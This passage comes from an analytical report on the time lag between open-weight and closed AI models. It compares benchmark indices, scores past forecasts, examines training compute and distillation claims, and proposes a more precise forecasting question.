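The lag dropped from more than 16 months to about two when Llama 3.1 405B came out on 23 July 2024. A series that starts in early 2024 therefore shows a huge fall, while one that starts in August 2024 shows the lag growing until the spring of 2026. Kimi K3 then reversed some of that growth.

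These averages are rough. For early 2026, Epoch AI's own average by the strict rule is six months, not seven, and the reason for the difference isn't clear. If the improved R1 of May 2025 had matched o1 instead of scoring just 0.6 points below it, the average for early 2025 would be about three months, and the lag would have grown even more afterwards.

The averages support the WeirdML team's finding that the lag grew after R1, but they are not independent evidence, because both rely on many of the same benchmark scores. AISI's own hacking tests suggest that the lag shrank. But AISI's two ranges overlap, and Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 465* that AISI could place V4 Pro only somewhere between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out more than three months apart.

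Fitting a trend line to all the scores also avoids depending on single releases. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) did this in July for Chinese and American models, a split close to that between open-weight and closed models. On Artificial Analysis's index, the Chinese line is 2.9 months behind and crosses the American one in late 2027. On the ECI, it is 6.1 months behind and the lines never cross. Moonshot gains 13.8 ECI points a year and OpenAI gains 14.3, so the lag between those two companies is almost constant.

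Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fitted lines to METR's time horizons and estimated the lag at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It found that horizons were doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, the lag would shrink by about 0.4 months every month and disappear in roughly a year.

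That conclusion depends on the doubling time for closed models. In January, METR itself estimated a doubling time of 89 days (2.9 months) for the best models since 2024. If closed models are improving that fast, open-weight models, with a doubling time of 3.9 months, are falling further behind. It is also unclear which recent open-weight models Mozilla could include, since no METR result for a Chinese model after November 2025 has turned up. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy.

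### Why Epoch AI reported one year and then three months

In November 2024 Epoch AI put the lag at about one year, as TIME reported. Eleven months later it published an average lag of three months for a period that included all of 2023 and 2024. Open-weight models caught up in between, but that isn't the main reason the two estimates differ.

The first figure reflects long waits on single benchmarks, such as the 16 months from GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 405B. The second gives every ECI point equal weight, regardless of how long closed models stayed there. The best closed score rose slowly in 2023 and early 2024, so GPT-4's long lead covers few points and gets little weight.

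Later models brought the average lag down. DeepSeek V3 covered the three points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score 105 days after closed models had, and R1 then covered nearly seven more at an average lag of 2.8 months. The average over both ranges is three months. Epoch's November 2024 report came before both models, since V3 was released a month later. If the lag was also three months everywhere else, an overall average of 3.5 months means that the 14-month lag behind GPT-4 can apply to only about one point in twenty.

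Using the same index, Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. This comparison leaves out Meta's Llama models, which were among the best open-weight models until late 2024. It also seems to count the lag differently, because R1 was only 1.1 months behind by the strict rule, less than the four-month minimum. That minimum is probably the time from o1-preview to R1.

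The lenient match rule, by which Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2 as level with GPT-4 after 14 months, also shortened the October average. GPT-4's score is unusually uncertain. The May 2026 table puts it at 125.96, with an interval from 121.50 to 133.96. If the true score is at the bottom of that interval, Llama 3 70B, which scores 122.65, had already beaten GPT-4 by April 2024, 13 months after GPT-4's release. If it is at the top, DeepSeek V3 fell just short, and no open-weight model in the table beat GPT-4 until R1, at 22 months. The match rule resolves this uncertainty in the open-weight model's favor, so it uses only the lower part of the range.

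Epoch's May 2026 method decides a match by comparing the two models within each new fit, rather than by using these intervals, so errors the models share cancel out. But the interval for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 is only about half as wide as the original's, so much of the original's uncertainty is probably specific to that model. The comparison cannot remove this uncertainty, which makes an early match easier to record.

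### Counting from training, restricted release or public release

Counting from the end of GPT-4's training, 218 days before its release, lengthens Llama 3.1 405B's lag from 16 months to 23.5.

There are more dates to choose from for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access by 24 February 2026 and that the company released the model to a restricted group on 7 April. The first public model at about the same level, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score 161 on the ECI, compared with 160 for Fable 5.

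Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, which puts K3's lag at 1.2 months if we count from Fable 5's release. If Mythos Preview was about as good as Fable 5 on those tests, the lag was 3.3 months from Mythos Preview's restricted release and about five months from mid-February, when Cloutier and colleagues assume Anthropic finished training Mythos.

The starting date matters more now that some measured lags are so short. Counting OpenAI's 218-day delay lengthens Llama's lag behind GPT-4 by less than half, but counting Anthropic's shorter delay of about 114 days quadruples K3's lag behind Fable 5.

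The measured lag also depends on which date counts as an open-weight model's release. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, but according to Clark, AISI was still waiting for the weights when it said it would test the model. Measuring to the announcement date therefore slightly understates the lag until people could download K3.

On the ECI, Mythos Preview's release date does not yet affect the backward-looking lag, because no open-weight model in Epoch's September table comes close to 161. scaling01's trend line projects that Chinese models will reach that score on 7 March 2027, which would be 11 months after Mythos Preview's restricted release but about nine months after Fable 5's public release.

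But a model that a company holds back affects the score gap immediately. On 28 May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, the best closed model in Epoch's table. By scaling01's estimate, Kimi K2.6 was 9.4 points behind Mythos Preview, which most people could not use.

scaling01 suspects that K3 seemed to catch up in July because American companies were holding back their best models, and presumes that OpenAI had already finished training GPT-6. If OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra before K3, the score gap on 16 July would have been about nine points instead of five. But K3's strict lag would still have been 4.4 months, because GPT-5.4 Pro had passed its level in March. For the lag to be longer, a company would have had to finish a model as good as K3 well before March and keep it back.

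### How the score gap can widen while the lag stays level

Scores alone can make open-weight models seem to have lost ground even when their lag in time hasn't changed. Growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, according to Epoch AI. A constant six-month lag would produce a gap of 3 points at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI measured for models that don't reason at length, and 7 points at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

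Most of the present gap comes from this faster progress. If progress had been 6 points a year, the strict lag of about seven months in early 2026 would have meant a gap of 3.5 points instead of 8.

Mozilla also puts closed models' lead in scores at 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 in August 2024, close to zero in February 2025 and 3.3 in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. The article describes these figures as averages across leading benchmarks, but they are so close to the Arena percentages in Stanford's AI Index that they probably come from the same votes. If so, they are not additional evidence of a trend.

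On Artificial Analysis's index, the score gap changed quickly in 2026. Kimi K2.6 was three points behind the best closed models in April, GLM-5.2 was nine points behind in June, and Kimi K3 was three points behind in July. Artificial Analysis made the index harder between the first two results, so those two aren't strictly comparable. But the gap grew to nine points mainly because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 shortly before GLM-5.2 came out. Measured in time, GLM-5.2 was still only 3.4 months behind.

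## How the forecasts compare with the measurements

To score a yes/no forecast, we need a probability from before the outcome and a record of the outcome. Most of the forecasts lack one or the other, and only four have both. Metaculus shows only the final probability, 99%, for its question about a downloadable GPT-4. Manifold's *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* stood at 12% in September 2024, but we found no record of how it resolved.

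The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 15% to an event that happened scores (0.15 − 1)² = 0.72. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Date | Probability or range | Measure | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier open model on 1 January 2024 | autumn 2023 | about 5%, inferred | Metaculus' ruling | no | right, Brier 0.003 |
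| Frontier open model on 1 January 2025 | 27 December 2024 | 15% | Metaculus' ruling | yes | wrong, Brier 0.72 |
| Llama model first on Chatbot Arena | September 2024 | 18% | users' votes | no | right, Brier 0.03 |
| Chinese model in Arena's top three within a year | by January 2025 | 30% | users' votes | yes, R1 | wrong, Brier 0.49 |
| Downloadable model as good as GPT-4 before 2025 | from September 2023 | only the final 99% | Metaculus' ruling | yes, July 2024 | unscored |
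| Open model with GPT-4's capabilities before 2027 | none found | only the final 99% | Metaculus' ruling | yes | unscored |
| Open-source AI "unbeatable" by end of 2025 | September 2024 | 12% | leaderboards or business spending | none found | unscored |
| Google researcher: open models eventually eclipse OpenAI's | May 2023 | none | none | not by late 2026 | no deadline |
| Aschenbrenner: far more divergence | June 2024 | none | none | shorter lag, wider score gap on the ECI | wrong in months, right in points |
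| Zuckerberg: Llama the most advanced | July 2024 | none | none | Llama 4 fell short | wrong so far |
| teortaxesTex: o3's level possible by third quarter of 2025 | December 2024 | none | o3's level | one quarter late | near miss |
| Manifold traders: lag in 2027 | May 2026 | 9.3 months expected | average over many benchmarks | not due | open |
| Dborin: frontier open model on 3 December 2026 | 2026 | a single day | Artificial Analysis's index | 93 days behind on the Progress Index | wrong |

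The four Brier scores average 0.31, which is worse than answering 50% every time. More than half of the total comes from the question by RyanBeck and colleagues about 1 January 2025. Metaculus may have resolved that question wrongly, since o1 was well ahead of every open-weight model that day. The resolution depended on how Metaculus read the word "frontier", and if it had resolved the question no, the average would be 0.14.

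Four questions are too few to judge anyone's forecasting. Suppose each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening. Someone who says 70% every time will score better than someone who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 per question, and it would take more than 300 unrelated questions to distinguish that difference clearly from luck. The four questions here are also related, since both misses concern January 2025, when DeepSeek had just released V3 and was about to release R1.

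Aschenbrenner gave no number, but his prediction of growing divergence can be compared with the ECI. In June 2024 the best open-weight model was more than a year behind by the strict rule, and two years later the lag was about six months. The score gap widened, however, from about 5 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V2 in June 2024 to an average of 8 in early 2026. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* had already judged that his prediction was "not holding up well", because Epoch AI put the lag at about one year. That was weak evidence, since a single estimate of the lag doesn't show whether it is growing, but later measurements gave better grounds for the same verdict.

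Dborin based the 3 December date on the lag on Artificial Analysis's index. The average lag over 18 measures in the same article had stayed flat, which should have cast doubt on the date, because a flat trend gives no date at which the lag would reach zero.

### Carlini's baseline of 24 months

Carlini based his two-year baseline on the gap between GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, and Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released on 23 July 2024. By his own rule, that gap is 497 days, or 16.3 months, so the baseline was almost eight months too long.

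A literal reading of the rule gives an even shorter lag. The rule counts from the earliest closed model that matched the open one, which excludes GPT-4 because Llama 3.1 405B was better. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives the open model an ECI score of 128, the same as GPT-4o, which came out on 13 May 2024 and ranks one place higher. The lag from GPT-4o's release was 71 days, or 2.3 months.

The definition of a match, which Manifold copied, adds to the confusion. It requires the open model to have an average score "at least as high as the closed-source model", not the reverse. By that definition, Llama 3.1 405B matches GPT-4 and every weaker closed model before it, so the "earliest" match could be years older. A careful reader could have started from 2 or 16 months, and a trusting reader from 24.

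Carlini also said that the delay had been fairly consistent since GPT-2, which seems to fit GPT-3. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta released OPT-175B, a model of the same size, 23 months later, in May 2022. Epoch gives neither model an ECI score, so the comparison assumes that equal size meant roughly equal ability. Two years was probably a fair estimate in 2022 but out of date by the time Carlini used it.

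### How the 2027 question would resolve today

Carlini's readers answered with ranges, so the table compares three invented ranges with the latest measurements. The last, 12 to 36 months, is what a reader might have given by allowing a year either side of Carlini's 24 months.

| Measure | Lag | 3–12 months | 6–18 months | 12–36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, Epoch AI's average for early 2026 | 4 months | right | wrong | wrong |
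| ECI, Kimi K3 at release, strict rule | 4.4 months | right | wrong | wrong |
| Artificial Analysis's index, GLM-5.2 in June | 3.4 months | right | wrong | wrong |
| Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3 in July | 1.2 months | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months | right | right only at 6 | wrong |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months | right | right | wrong |
| Hacking, AISI | 4–7 months | right | right only from 6 | wrong |
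| Hacking, Epoch AI | 6–7 months | right | right | wrong |

The 24-month baseline does not match any of these measures. The middle range, 6 to 18 months, matches the private tests in *How far behind are open models?* but neither index.

Carlini's rule averages over many benchmarks, so indices that combine many benchmarks fit it best. A hacking index covers only one subject and shouldn't settle the question. But Carlini doesn't specify which benchmarks to use or how to weight them, so 1.2 months and 4.4 months are both valid estimates of how far Kimi K3 trails closed models.

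Manifold's traders gave even odds to a lag of more than six months, which looks reasonable because Interconnects estimates that the lag on the ECI has been roughly 3 to 7 months since R1. The 26% chance they gave to a lag of more than twelve months is harder to defend. No current measurement in the table reaches twelve months, although voters on Arena put the best open-weight models about a year behind in November.

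### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In 2023, a Google researcher wrote that the gap was closing and expected hobbyists to close it by stacking $100 updates on small models. The open-weight models that caught up came from companies with a lot of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, about four times as many as Meta's Llama 2 70B.

In November 2024, Epoch AI wrote that the lag could shrink if Meta published Llama 4. The lag did shrink, but because of DeepSeek, which released V3 and R1 before Llama 4 came out. Meta has since stopped publishing the weights of its best models. Muse Spark, its highest-scoring model in Epoch's May table, is available only through Meta's own interface.

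Aschenbrenner's estimates imply that the leading companies' secrets should have given them a lead of 10 to 19 months, but R1 reached o1-preview's level on several benchmarks in 4.3 months. He also expected the secrets to leak to China, which would have shortened the lead. Without evidence about whether such leaks happened, we can't tell whether he misjudged the value of secrecy or was right about the leaks.

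### Did rising costs hold open models back?

If the cost of training were the main cause of the lag, open-weight developers with less computing power should fall further behind. The next table pairs open-weight models with closed models of roughly the same ability. The figure for Llama 3.1 405B comes from *LLaMa*, a July 2024 page of study notes, and the rest are Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

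| Open-weight model | Operations | Closed model | Operations | Closed ÷ open | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 | 16 months |
| R1 of May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 8 | 3 months |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 104 | half a month |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 7 | 8.5 months |

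The pattern is nearly the opposite of what the cost argument predicts. Meta used almost twice as much computing power for Llama 3.1 405B as OpenAI had for GPT-4, and took 16 months to catch up. Sixteen days after xAI released Grok 4, Alibaba's Qwen3 model came within 1.6 ECI points of it with about a hundredth of the computing power. Even if Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is several times too high, Alibaba used far less computing power for a model that was almost as capable.

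These estimates also don't show closed companies' spending growing faster than open-weight developers', as the cost argument requires. DeepSeek's training compute tripled in the 16 months from V3 to V4 Pro, while OpenAI's roughly tripled in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A figure for one model may leave out earlier experiments, including the failed ones that the company going first has to pay for. That would make the leader's real costs higher than the table suggests, but it would also help explain why following is cheap.

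No estimate of Kimi K3's training compute has been found. If Moonshot needed several times as much compute as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, money may be starting to matter more.

In Metaculus' *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude*, forecasters predict when the public will be able to download models that exceed GPT-4's training compute by various powers of ten. Seven people had answered by early 2025. For one of the thresholds, their median was 23 August 2027, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from August 2026 to November 2028. Ten times GPT-4's compute would be 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations, about 22 times what V4 Pro took, and no downloadable model trained with that much compute has been found.

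Open-weight models may still be on schedule or ahead of it. DeepSeek V3 scores 7 points above the original GPT-4 on the ECI and took less than a sixth of the computing power to train. Someone who used the Metaculus question to predict when open-weight models would pass GPT-4 would have chosen a date years too late.

Progress in training methods partly explains why the followers needed so little compute, since a later model can use better methods. But if DeepSeek and OpenAI had equally efficient methods on any given date, those methods would have had to become 7 times as efficient in the 8.5 months between GPT-5 and V4 Pro, a rate of about 15-fold a year. That is close to the 18-fold yearly growth that Aschenbrenner expected from better methods and more hardware together. For R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same assumption would require an eightfold improvement in three months, which isn't believable,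 so DeepSeek must have had some other advantage. It may have had more efficient methods than its American rivals, tuned its models to the benchmarks, or trained them on closed models' answers.

### Distillation

Companies with closed models favor the last explanation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' output, and Anthropic later made similar accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot. When *Nature* published their R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages they had trained on contained text written by other AI models.

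We can't tell from either side's claims how many months distillation saves. A company can show that somebody collected millions of its model's answers without showing that they made much difference, and a developer can benefit from such answers without meaning to. Both sides also have a stake in the answer, because closed companies want protection from copying and open-weight developers want credit for their methods.

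We found no measurement of how training on closed models' answers affects the lag. The obvious experiment is to train the same model twice, with and without those answers, and compare the scores. The best closed ECI score rises by about 14 points a year, so a 3.5-point gain from the answers would equal about three months of progress. But a full-sized training run is expensive, and the developers who could afford one have little reason to publish the result.

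R1's timing and score make it unlikely that DeepSeek merely copied closed models. When R1 was released, the only closed model that scored higher on the ECI was o1, which had come out just 34 days earlier. DeepSeek had time to learn from o1-preview and o1-mini, but R1 scored 3 points above both. This doesn't rule out distillation, because a model can sometimes surpass the one it learned from, especially with further training of its own.

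We might also expect distillation to help most with common requests and least with unusual tasks. Epoch AI did find a longer lag on furniture assembly, about seven months, than on its general index. But tuning to public benchmarks would produce the same pattern, so this result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Rewriting a failed question

Questions that are easy to settle tend to matter less. *Long list of AI questions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, marks its questions with stars, apparently for importance. It gives one star to how long an open model will take to match GPT-4 on MMLU, which anyone can check by looking up the scores, and two to how long it will take to match GPT-4's mean benchmark score. It gives three stars to the gap between the first AI that could automate 65% of current labour and a free equivalent, but nobody has a test that would settle that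 question.

The middle question is about right for measuring the lag, provided that its author settles the details first. Manifold traders saw what happens otherwise in their market on the November 2023 GPT-4, which left both the benchmarks and the meaning of "codebase" open. It could have read like this:

> **How many months after 6 November 2023 will an open-weight model first beat gpt-4-1106-preview?** A model counts from the first day on which anyone can legally download its full weights, whatever the licence. Its code and training data don't have to be public. The models are compared on the average of four equally weighted scores: MMLU, MATH, HumanEval, and 200 new questions that the market's author keeps private until it closes. The author tests both models with a script, published with the market, that fixes the prompts, tools, number of attempts and token limit. Developers' own scores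 don't count. The open-weight model wins if its average is at least 3 points higher. If none has won by 31 December 2025, the answer is "more than 25 months". If the author is away for two weeks, a Manifold moderator takes over the script and the private questions.

The exact model name specifies which GPT-4 is meant. The private questions make it harder for a model to win by memorising the answers to MMLU. The script avoids the mismatched and missing scores that complicated the Meta market. The 3-point margin prevents a lucky run from settling the question, but makes the lag slightly longer.

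The script can't compare every model fairly. Interconnects notes that CAISI and Epoch AI test coding with a simple loop and a fixed number of tokens, while developers train their models to work inside products such as Claude Code. A model that depends on its developer's product would do worse under the script than it does for customers. The script's author still has to choose one setup and state it in advance, because traders can allow for a known bias but not for a decision made later.

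A question about the general lag, like Carlini's, also needs to specify whether the lag is counted once per release or every day. It needs to name a single index, version and date, because refitting the ECI cut GLM-5.1's lag by more than three months.

The rewritten market would probably have resolved in the summer of 2024, whereas the actual one refunded its 73 traders' play money. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, it scored higher on the ECI than every closed model older than GPT-4o, so the answer would have been about 8.5 months, or less if an earlier open-weight model had already qualified.
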